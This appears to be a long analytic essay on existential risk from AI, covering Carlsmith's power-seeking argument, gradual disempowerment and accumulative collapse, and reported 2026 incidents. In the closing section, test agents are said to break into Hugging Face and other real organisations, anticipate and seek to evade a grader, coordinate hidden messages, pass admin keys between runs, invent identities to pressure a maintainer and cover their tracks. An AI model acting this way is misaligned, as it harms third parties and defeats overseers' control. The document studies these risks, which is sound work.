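Carlsmith's version also avoids the ambiguity. By "more intelligent" he means better at things like planning, learning and communicating. A system that was superb at hacking and strategy but never questioned its objectives would meet his definition. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. Their objection therefore leaves open whether instrumental intelligence is enough to escape human control. They are right that people who simply assume a superintelligence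 tend to skip this question.

### Why most goals favour staying in operation

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals lead a planner to many of the same intermediate goals. Bostrom, building on earlier work by Steve Omohundro, listed five: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming better at thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. A system could pursue all of these without valuing any of them for its own sake.

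Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns. Because of a flaw in its objectives, it sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. This could do serious but limited harm. The system would be much more dangerous if it also broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers' attempts to remove it from the grid. He claims that a capable, strategically aware planner with a flawed goal would by default have reasons to do such things, because power helps with almost any objective.

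Persistence matters because the longer an agent's goal lasts, the more useful survival is to it. An agent that has to book one flight gains almost nothing from still existing next week, while one that has to keep a business profitable indefinitely can benefit every month from spare money and a second server. Long-running goals also give a system a reason to wait. Carlsmith points out that a system with sufficiently long-term objectives might behave well for years after its release, until openly seeking power was worth the risk of detection. A self-sovereign agent is the extreme case, since it has to keep itself running to do anything else. This suggests the modest precaution of giving agents tasks with a defined end point.

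Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. OpenAI trained two teams of simple agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves with blocks. When the seekers began using a ramp to get over the walls, the hiders learned to lock the ramp away first. Both teams learned to control useful objects although nobody had rewarded them for that. But the world was tiny, and it is unclear how far the agents planned. The researchers also weren't trying to discourage the behaviour, and the game included no humans whom the agents might have resisted.

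A common objection is that people are strategic planners too, and most of them don't try to take over the world. Carlsmith answers that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Humans are restrained by other people of roughly equal ability, by laws and by their own consciences. A system much more capable than anything around it would not face the first restraint, and might not face the others. This is a good reply, but it also supports the governance framing, because institutions can make power harder for software to get.

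The argument that AI systems would seek power relies on the usefulness of power, so it would apply to a planner with any history. Others object that humans seek power because evolution selected for it and that AI systems will have a different history, but this does not address the argument. A better objection is that training could teach a system never to consider plans that involve seizing power. Developers have every reason to train for this, whereas evolution never selected for it. Carlsmith takes the possibility seriously but thinks it would be delicate to achieve, because the system would have to understand that power would help it and consistently not act on that knowledge. He names instrumental convergence as one of the topics on which his own abstractions are most likely to mislead.

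### Objections to each premise

People who doubt that such systems are feasible often also doubt that superintelligence is a coherent concept. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call it incoherent as usually conceived. Even if they are right, the premise requires only systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power. The premise would fail if chance and complexity kept AI near the human level at all of those tasks, but that claim is much harder to defend for hacking than for predicting elections.

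One objection to the premise about incentives is that companies might get what they want from specialised tools that don't plan. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's work with several models: one proposes strategies, another predicts earnings, and a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find the strategy legal and ethical. The combination pursues the company's profits even though no single model does, so he thinks dividing up the work may not avoid the problem. Humans could do some of the checking in such a system, but competition would put pressure on companies to remove them as the rest of it got faster. The popularity of agents like OpenClaw also suggests that people will pay for systems that plan.

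Carlsmith gives only a 40% probability to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build than useful ones, largely because a developer may only need a system to behave well in the situations it will actually meet, rather than in every conceivable one. Testing and limited access both help with this. The main reply is that a system might behave differently once it is no longer being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which adapts his argument, makes this more explicit by listing as one of its preconditions that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Safety efforts could also fail without deception, since a company may release a system it knows is defective because a competitor is about to release something similar.

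Smaller failures would probably alarm people into acting before any failure cost $1 trillion. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, by Carlsmith's comparison, and companies have strong reasons to avoid losses of that size. But developers differ greatly in caution, and much of the damage would fall on other people. Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to go ahead and others to follow to avoid being left behind. His wording is also too narrow, because it covers only systems in use, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

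The largest step in the argument is from great damage to people permanently losing power. People could recall products, pass laws or agree on international bans. They have held back from technologies before. Nuclear accidents contributed to a retreat from nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and human cloning has remained off limits mainly for ethical reasons. A system seeking power would also need things that take time to build and are hard to hide, such as laboratories and chip factories. Carlsmith accepts all of this but replies that correction could still come too late if AI began to improve itself quickly. Even slow progress wouldn't help, he adds, if safer methods put careful developers at such a disadvantage that they kept losing to careless ones. Much of this premise also depends on how software could do physical harm, which is a separate problem.

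Finally, someone might welcome a future run by AI if the systems were conscious and wise, or simply happy. Carlsmith agrees that people might one day be right to share power with such systems. He objects to people having no choice about it, and he thinks that if they lost control of the future by accident, it would very probably be much worse than the futures they could have had.

### What happens when the probabilities are multiplied

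Six premises with a probability of 0.8 each sound like a strong case. But the conclusion needs all of them, and 0.8 multiplied by itself six times is about 0.26. At 0.5 each, the result is about 0.016, or one chance in 64. Carlsmith's figures give

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives no new figures for the individual premises, but treating the first two as certain and leaving the rest alone would raise the product to about 10%.

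Multiplying is correct as long as each number is the probability of a premise given that all the earlier ones are true. Such probabilities are difficult to estimate well, because doing so means imagining a world in which several alarming things have already happened. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of the six premises has a probability of 0.95, and if it is easy, 0.65. Taken alone, each premise has a probability of 0.8. Yet the chance that all six are true is about 0.41, well above the 0.26 that comes from multiplying 0.8 by itself for six premises. Somebody who had seen the first five come true should give the sixth a probability of about 0.91, because the first five would be evidence that control is hard.

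A second problem is that people hesitate to call anything 95% likely, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the final estimate. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith tried to guard against it by restating his argument with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%, again giving about 5%. He doesn't think this proves much, because he was already used to thinking in six premises. Using fewer premises can also hide assumptions that deserve attention.

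The product also covers only one route to disaster. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that lacks one of the three properties might seek power anyway. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative route, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down, and no system needs to seek power. If two independent routes each had a 5% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one would do so is 9.75%. Carlsmith therefore describes estimates based on his premises as lower bounds, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. This holds only if the numbers for the premises aren't too high.

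He doesn't claim much precision. When he put low and high guesses into the calculation, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also notes that he mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues who already worry about it, which may have influenced him in ways he can't correct.

I find the calculation most useful for locating disagreements.

A reader who expects testing to work well can lower the probability of the safety premise from 40% to 10%, which reduces the total to about 1.3%. Someone who thinks people will fail to correct a disaster already under way can raise the probability of that failure from 40% to 80%, which doubles the original total.

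### Starting from disaster

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, would reject a figure like 5% as far too low. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally for any superintelligence built with methods like today's. They argue that developers train AI systems without understanding the result, so they can't choose a system's goals, and that almost any goal a superintelligence pursued would lead to human extinction.

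Yudkowsky also expects AI systems to develop planning without anyone asking for it. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, he suggests that this may happen whenever people optimise anything hard enough. His example is natural selection, which doesn't plan but eventually produced humans, who do. He therefore thinks developers should build systems that never look for ways to kill them, and shouldn't settle for systems that look and find none.

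Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion depends on the assumptions that training normally produces bad goals and that a superintelligence would win any conflict. Someone who accepts both will find most of Carlsmith's premises close to certain. But evidence from existing systems can't yet establish either assumption for a machine far beyond human ability.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) also starts with an argument for disaster, but uses it to organise the disagreement about whether humanity will survive. The argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper describes four ways people might survive, in each of which one of the premises is false.

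| Survival story | What saves humanity |
|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful |
| Cultural plateau | People ban the research that would make it so |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that would |

The commentary *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) supports this reversal of the usual debate, in which people assume that humanity will continue and then ask what might go wrong. The reversal makes optimists say what they are relying on. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, rely mainly on oversight and on doubts about how powerful AI can become. A ban and oversight both need working institutions, so half the items on the list are forms of governance, even though the danger is extinction.

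Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of success, regardless of what happens to the others, the chance of destruction is about 6%. If each has only a 10% chance of success, the chance of destruction is about 66%. But the stories could easily fail together. Unexpectedly fast progress would rule out a technical plateau and leave less time to agree on a ban or develop reliable tests.

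One objection is that powerful agents don't always destroy their rivals; states, for example, have been able to deter one another. In their responses to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. They add that alignment would have to last for thousands of years, and that over such a period states too might cause an extinction-level catastrophe. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 63% over 1,000 years. But there is no particular reason to expect the risk to stay constant, because people might get better or worse at controlling AI.

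Critics also point out a real gap in the argument, which is that instrumental convergence may not lead to destruction. It may be easier for an AI system to trade for resources than to fight for them. Carlsmith himself says that a system could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services. Killing people would serve its goals only if they threatened it or competed with it for something it needed, and people might permanently take away its power long before it was able to try.

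### Control of the internet and human extinction

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much more specific forecast in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worried that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a swarm of agents as badly misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under common control). He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the damage could keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

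The forecast describes what a swarm could do, but it gives no probability that one will do it and doesn't mention extinction. News reports tended to place it beside claims about extinction. NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months* also quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, as saying that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) quotes another former employee, Joe Benton, who wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition". According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), one of Anthropic's safety leads put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. These statements show that some people close to the technology take extinction seriously.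 They are much weaker evidence that it will happen, because the quotations don't explain how the speakers think AI would cause it.

Security specialists disputed the forecast itself. In Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify says that a single takeover is hard to imagine because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies, and that people should first ask what "take over" means in practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, argues that a swarm of agents would be expensive because it needs AI models and a lot of computing power, while an ordinary botnet runs on other people's devices for almost nothing. A company that provides the model can cut the swarm off, and attackers who use an open model still have to pay for computers. His argument is weaker if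 the swarm can steal enough computing power.

Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel takes the threat more seriously. He told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. He and Dhamani could both be right, since an attack can be extremely expensive without reaching the whole internet.

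Carlsmith's premises help show how far even a successful takeover would be from extinction. He put the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion and that of the Chernobyl disaster at about $770 billion, so Amodei's figure is in the range of the worst disasters of recent decades but below the $1 trillion that Carlsmith used as an example of high-impact damage. A swarm that passed this threshold would still have to turn its control of computers into permanent power over nearly everyone. On Carlsmith's 2021 figures, if the first four premises were certain, the remaining risk would be 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%. That is alarmingly high, but it means he thought recovery more likely than not, even after a disaster larger than the one Amodei describes.

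Amodei thinks the risks can be reduced. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he criticised "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that this caricatured people who were more worried than Amodei and made Amodei's own position look like the sensible middle. Amodei has since called for slower progress, but he hasn't adopted the conclusion of those more worried people. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes a second essay, from the end of November 2026, in which he says he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

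If a botnet took over most of the internet, people might have to shut down networks or replace enormous numbers of computers to get rid of it. Carlsmith mentions such an extreme "reset" as a possible last resort against a system that has made too many copies of itself. The reset would interrupt payments, hospitals and food deliveries, and many people could die. By Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, this would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovered.

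## Can failures of governance add up to an existential catastrophe?

Recovery from a botnet that took over most of the internet would depend partly on the state of society at the time. A country with money in reserve, working institutions and citizens who trusted each other would probably recover, but one that had been losing all three for years might not. Kasirzadeh builds a theory of existential risk around this possibility in a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*.

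Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes an existential catastrophe through one abrupt, large-scale event. The power-seeking argument usually ends this way. On the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually make society less resilient, until a triggering event brings about a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where greenhouse gas emissions that each seem minor add up to a major effect.

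### How a modest shock could bring down a society

She uses systems analysis, which treats the world as connected parts and traces how a disturbance in one reaches the others. She concentrates on three subsystems. In the economy, AI replaces routine office work, and trading programs react to one another faster than people can follow. In politics, AI makes propaganda and surveillance cheaper. Citizens resist the surveillance, and governments respond with more of it. In the military, rival states build AI into their defences, which changes what researchers work on and how much the states fear each other.

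A disturbance may start with something as small as a bug in one model and spread to whatever depends on that model. It can grow through an error cascade, where each system builds on the faulty output of the one before, or through a feedback loop, where the disturbance returns to its source larger each time. Eventually the whole system may reach a critical threshold, where a small change moves it abruptly from one state to another.

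Kasirzadeh gives no equations, but some simple arithmetic shows why the size of the final shock may hardly matter. Suppose every failure causes r further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

failures in total, as long as r is below 1. That makes 2 failures when r is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At 1 or above, the failures can go on spreading until they run out of things to break. The shock is the same each time, and only the slack in the system has changed.

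In her commentary on survival stories, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses financial crises as her model case. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. For a long time this did no visible harm, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. So no series of small failures alarmed regulators before the banks had become fragile enough for a large one.

### The MISTER scenario

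Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The scenario is set in 2040, and its figures are invented.

By then, personalised propaganda has made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and assemble them into botnets with some of the abilities of agents. Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then the collapse begins:

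1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts stop essential services and bring down financial markets that AI had already made unstable.
3. People riot, and the divisions left by years of disinformation get in the way of restoring order.
4. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail, because errors that were minor in normal conditions become serious in a crisis.
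5. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the damage may become irreversible.

The scenario is a poor test of the hypothesis, because a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents isn't a modest shock and would be a disaster even in a healthy society. Its background also includes terrorists using AI to design deadlier pathogens, which many people would consider a danger to humanity by itself. A better illustration would start with a shock that countries easily survive today, such as a regional blackout, and show how it could destroy the world of 2040. Kasirzadeh also doesn't explain why war and breakdown would make recovery permanently impossible rather than just difficult.

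### Losing influence while everything works

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a future that could come about without any system breaking down. They think economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these systems can't run without people. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even dictators need police officers who will obey.

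If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, institutions would lose much of their reason to look after people. Companies and states that insisted on human staff would fall behind those that didn't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make AI harder to do without. Culture could change in a similar way. Ideologies that ruined their followers used to die out with them, but an ideology spread by AI systems wouldn't need healthy human followers.

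Attempts to correct one system can weaken another, a problem Kulveit and colleagues call "shifting the burden." For example, a state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes that could happen without any person or AI system planning them. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but have less and less say in what the economy produces or what governments do. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic necessities.

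*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a taxonomy of AI dangers, groups both theories under "gradual loss of control", which hides an important difference. In Kasirzadeh's account, harms weaken society until something breaks it, whereas in Kulveit's, society could run smoothly to the end. More reliable AI would make the blackouts of 2040 less likely, but it would also give employers another reason to replace people. Keeping enough trained staff to run a hospital by hand would help against both dangers.

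Growing fragility might at least cause some outages and market crashes that serve as warnings, whereas gradual disempowerment could look like prosperity. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. Rising American wages in 2026 are therefore not evidence against their theory, but because the theory predicts early gains, it is hard to test before it is too late to act.

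### Many lawful agents

Neither account focuses on self-sovereign agents, but a hypothetical case shows how both could apply to them. Suppose thousands of persistent agents run small online businesses. Each operates through a registered company, pays its taxes and delivers what it sells. Some do bookkeeping for little more than the cost of their computing, some trade goods and adjust their prices every few minutes, and others charge a small fee to file appeals against welfare benefit decisions.

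Customers gain from each of these services. But bookkeepers lose their clients and young people stop learning the trade, so after ten years hardly anyone can check the agents' accounts. Prices start to move together because the agents react to one another, and a competition authority looks for a secret agreement and finds none.

The benefits office can decide 1,000 appeals a week, and it used to receive 900. Now that filing costs almost nothing, it receives 3,000. After a year the backlog is 104,000 appeals, which is two years' work. The office buys an AI system to decide appeals. At first an official reads every decision, but the official is now the slowest and most expensive part of the process, and the next budget cuts the post. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that humans will lose control of institutions mainly in this way,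 because institutions treat human judgement as a cost. The argument is plausible, but it describes an incentive without measuring how often institutions act on it.

Courts can't do much here, because nobody has broken the law. Shutting down one agent wouldn't help either, because others would take over its customers, so the risk is structural. If most of the agents and the office's own system ran on the same model, a single fault could stop bookkeeping, trade and benefits on the same day. Kasirzadeh describes this route to disaster. Kulveit describes another, in which people matter less every year without any such fault.

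A legislature could still correct all this, for example by limiting automated filings or guaranteeing everyone a hearing before a human. But legislators might stop wanting to. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, compares a state funded by AI revenue to one that is funded by oil and can neglect its citizens. It overstates the comparison by wrongly claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Citizens of those countries are fairly comfortable but have little say in government, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway also has plenty of oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and has remained one. This suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a great deal.

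### Who would own the agents?

The main economic objection is that people would own the AI. In his interview on gradual disempowerment, Rob Wiblin asks how people could lose income if they own all the systems and collect all the profits. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that wages might disappear, but income from capital would go to human owners, who would spend it on things that humans want. It adds that if AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people.

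A self-sovereign agent would be an exception, because it keeps its earnings and spends them on servers. Kulveit and colleagues briefly mention AI systems that effectively own themselves, but it is unclear why competition would produce them. An owner can let an agent earn money without supervision and still collect the profit, so an agent with no owner has no obvious advantage. Ownerless agents might still appear if an owner died or lost interest, or if somebody released one on principle. There would have to be a great many of them to change what a whole economy produced.

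Ownership doesn't fully answer the worry, though. Someone who collects an agent's profits without ever looking at what it does has an income but little influence, and most people own very little capital. The notes accept that gradual disempowerment could leave a small group of owners and officials with nearly all the power, but describe it as doubtful that this group would also lose power unless the AI systems were misaligned. The leaders of a few states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen, and these leaders would be few enough to agree on a response. The notes include a guess that losing all human control despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

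That is only a guess, but the reasoning behind it is sound. It weakens the claim that everyone would lose power, but does much less to weaken the claim that nearly everyone would. A defender can also reply that an AI system may faithfully serve a company or ministry whose interests have diverged from those of the people in it.

### Can anyone measure the thresholds?

Kasirzadeh does not specify the critical thresholds. She suggests combining risk assessments, historical trends and expert opinion, and says that researchers still need to build models of the feedback and test them against historical data and experiments. That will be hard because estimates matter most near the threshold, where a small error in r greatly changes the expected number of failures. In the arithmetic above, a regulator who estimated r at 0.95, give or take 0.04, could expect anywhere from 11 to 100 failures.

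Vredenburgh suggests stress tests, which don't require anyone to know exactly where the threshold is. Since the financial crisis of 2008, central banks have used them to see whether a bank could survive a sudden shock. A city might similarly switch off its AI systems for a day to find out whether its hospitals and benefits office could cope. Such a test could reveal fragility, but it would provide little evidence of whether people were losing influence.

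Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Statisticians could measure some of these, but nobody knows what level should cause alarm. Another proposed indicator, the complexity of legislation, is weak because tax codes were hard to understand long before AI.

Small steps also make it hard to be cautious. Suppose 1,000 separate decisions to deploy AI each add a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. Together they add about 9.5%, yet no single decision looks reckless. As Vredenburgh points out, a rule against policies with a serious enough chance of disaster would allow each one, unless someone judged them all together.

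### Would people resist, and could they recover?

Past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more closely connected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic spread around the world within months and killed millions of people, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it supports her point about spread without showing that the damage would be permanent.

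Both theories may also underestimate opposition. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that they include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects disruptive technology to provoke organised resistance, as it did when the Luddites smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812. The workers whom AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may help them organise, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on its use. The European Union also protects workers more strongly than the United States does, while China's government controls more tightly how companies deploy AI. Given this resistance and these differences between countries, Jedlička doubts that people everywhere would enter the same permanent condition without a struggle.

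In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance and riot during the blackouts, so he exaggerates when he suggests that the public just watches. But he is right that resistance never improves anything there.

The history of resistance is less encouraging than it first appears. The Luddites lost, and Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation across a whole field, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under an old law inspired by worries about automation. Unrest in one country also does little to change policy in another, and a country that gives up AI may fall behind those that keep it. Jedlička himself warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier technological traps may have been lucky.

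*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a simpler argument for optimism, that slow problems leave time to understand and respond to them. This is true as long as people can still respond. In the benefits office, reversing course would be easy in the first year, while trained officials still worked there. After ten years, someone would have to train new officials, and perhaps persuade the government to pay for the training even though it did not need citizens' votes or taxes.

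### Does "existential" still mean anything?

Kasirzadeh notes that Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", which excludes slow erosion. But Ord's definition of existential risk doesn't depend on speed, so a permanent loss of control could meet it even if it took fifty years.

Relative disempowerment is the hardest case to call existential. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's level. That fits Ord's definition if people could never regain control. They call the process "effectively irreversible", but their evidence mostly shows why people would have trouble stopping it, which does not show that the loss would be permanent. For now, "catastrophic" is the safer word. Kasirzadeh allows for this by offering a weaker version of her hypothesis that concerns only catastrophic risk.

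Vredenburgh would also widen the term to include a future in which AI systems take so many resources that human lives are barely worth living. Cappelen and colleagues don't object in principle, since they think the definition depends on what is useful. But they doubt that such a future would last, because AI systems that competed for resources hard enough to reduce people to subsistence would probably not stop there. They also point out that the speed of a catastrophe is separate from its outcome. A sudden nuclear war could leave survivors in lasting misery, and AI systems could accumulate power slowly and then destroy humanity suddenly.

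That last possibility blurs the line between decisive and accumulative risk. A society that had already handed its bookkeeping, benefits and police to AI would be much easier for a hostile system to take over. A small group of people with very capable AI could exploit the same weakness to seize power, even if the AI never formed a plan of its own.

Kasirzadeh hopes her account can reconcile people who worry about social harms with those who worry about extinction. It shows that someone who works on surveillance or market stability may also be reducing existential risk. But Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every mechanism in it and still expect societies to recover, so the dispute about severity remains. The two camps would also disagree about where to spend money. Kasirzadeh recommends central control over the most advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe, and a network of regulators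 watching different sectors to catch accumulating harms. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years will spend nearly everything on central control, because accumulating harms wouldn't have time to matter.

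## What do the incidents of 2026 show?

Before the summer of 2026, people who argued about losing control of AI could draw on little except theory, small experiments and tests in invented settings. Then OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real people or organisations. All of the agents were taking tests of hacking ability, and the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the most that the models could do. The testers also supplied the computers and paid for everything, so none of the agents was self-sovereign.

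### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible.

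The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of these tasks have never been solved by any model. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone and without internet access. But about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through a shared internal service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the unsolved ones.

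*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of what the agents did. Two of the three researchers work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI going through more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

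Within hours the agents could calculate the flag for any task, but they didn't submit the flags. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to get around the check they expected, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

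On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. By the following afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and roughly 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

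The project outlasted many of its agents because each agent could read what the others had written. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget, which then coordinated hundreds of other agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator control of the internal service.

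OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. They began leaving notes for each other in May, and an internal team saw some of this around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity knocked the service out, and OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator rights. It fixed the flaw they had used, wiped the messages and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were leaving each other messages again the next day.

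### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins.

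These agents didn't have to break out of anything. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but after a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment, the internet was open. Three models took part, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** went looking for an invented company and found a real one with the same name. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
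- **Claude Mythos 5** published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Early in the run, its reasoning noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

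Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the internal model was the newest of the three. But the comparison is weak, as Anthropic acknowledges, because the models had different tasks and encountered different evidence.

### Invented identities in a British test

Confusion explains less of the British case. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several people, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also left public messages for other agents, some of which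 later reused its accounts.

AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. One agent took most of the 19 actions during a single long effort, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would take such actions elsewhere.

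In some runs, a badly written prompt made the challenge seem to have no legitimate solution. Agents also overstepped in runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so flawed prompts can't be the whole explanation. AISI found no real-world harm, but it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

### Authority, aims and discovery

| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models | AISI's agents |
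|---|---|---|---|
| Did they exceed their authority? | Yes, and many wrote that the attack was out of scope | Yes, but they had no stated limits on where to search and had false information about the internet | Yes, although nobody had told them not to deceive people |
| Did they pursue an aim beyond the task? | Partly: they also helped other agents, sometimes at the expense of their own task | Anthropic found none | AISI traces the actions to the task |
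| Did they continue once discovered? | New agents resumed after the clean-up of early July, but nobody told them to stop | Nobody discovered them at the time | Yes, one covered its tracks after a public challenge |
| Which human decision would probably have prevented it? | Keeping the tests off until the agents had no shared service to misuse | Checking for internet access before the tests | Restricting internet access and watching the runs live |

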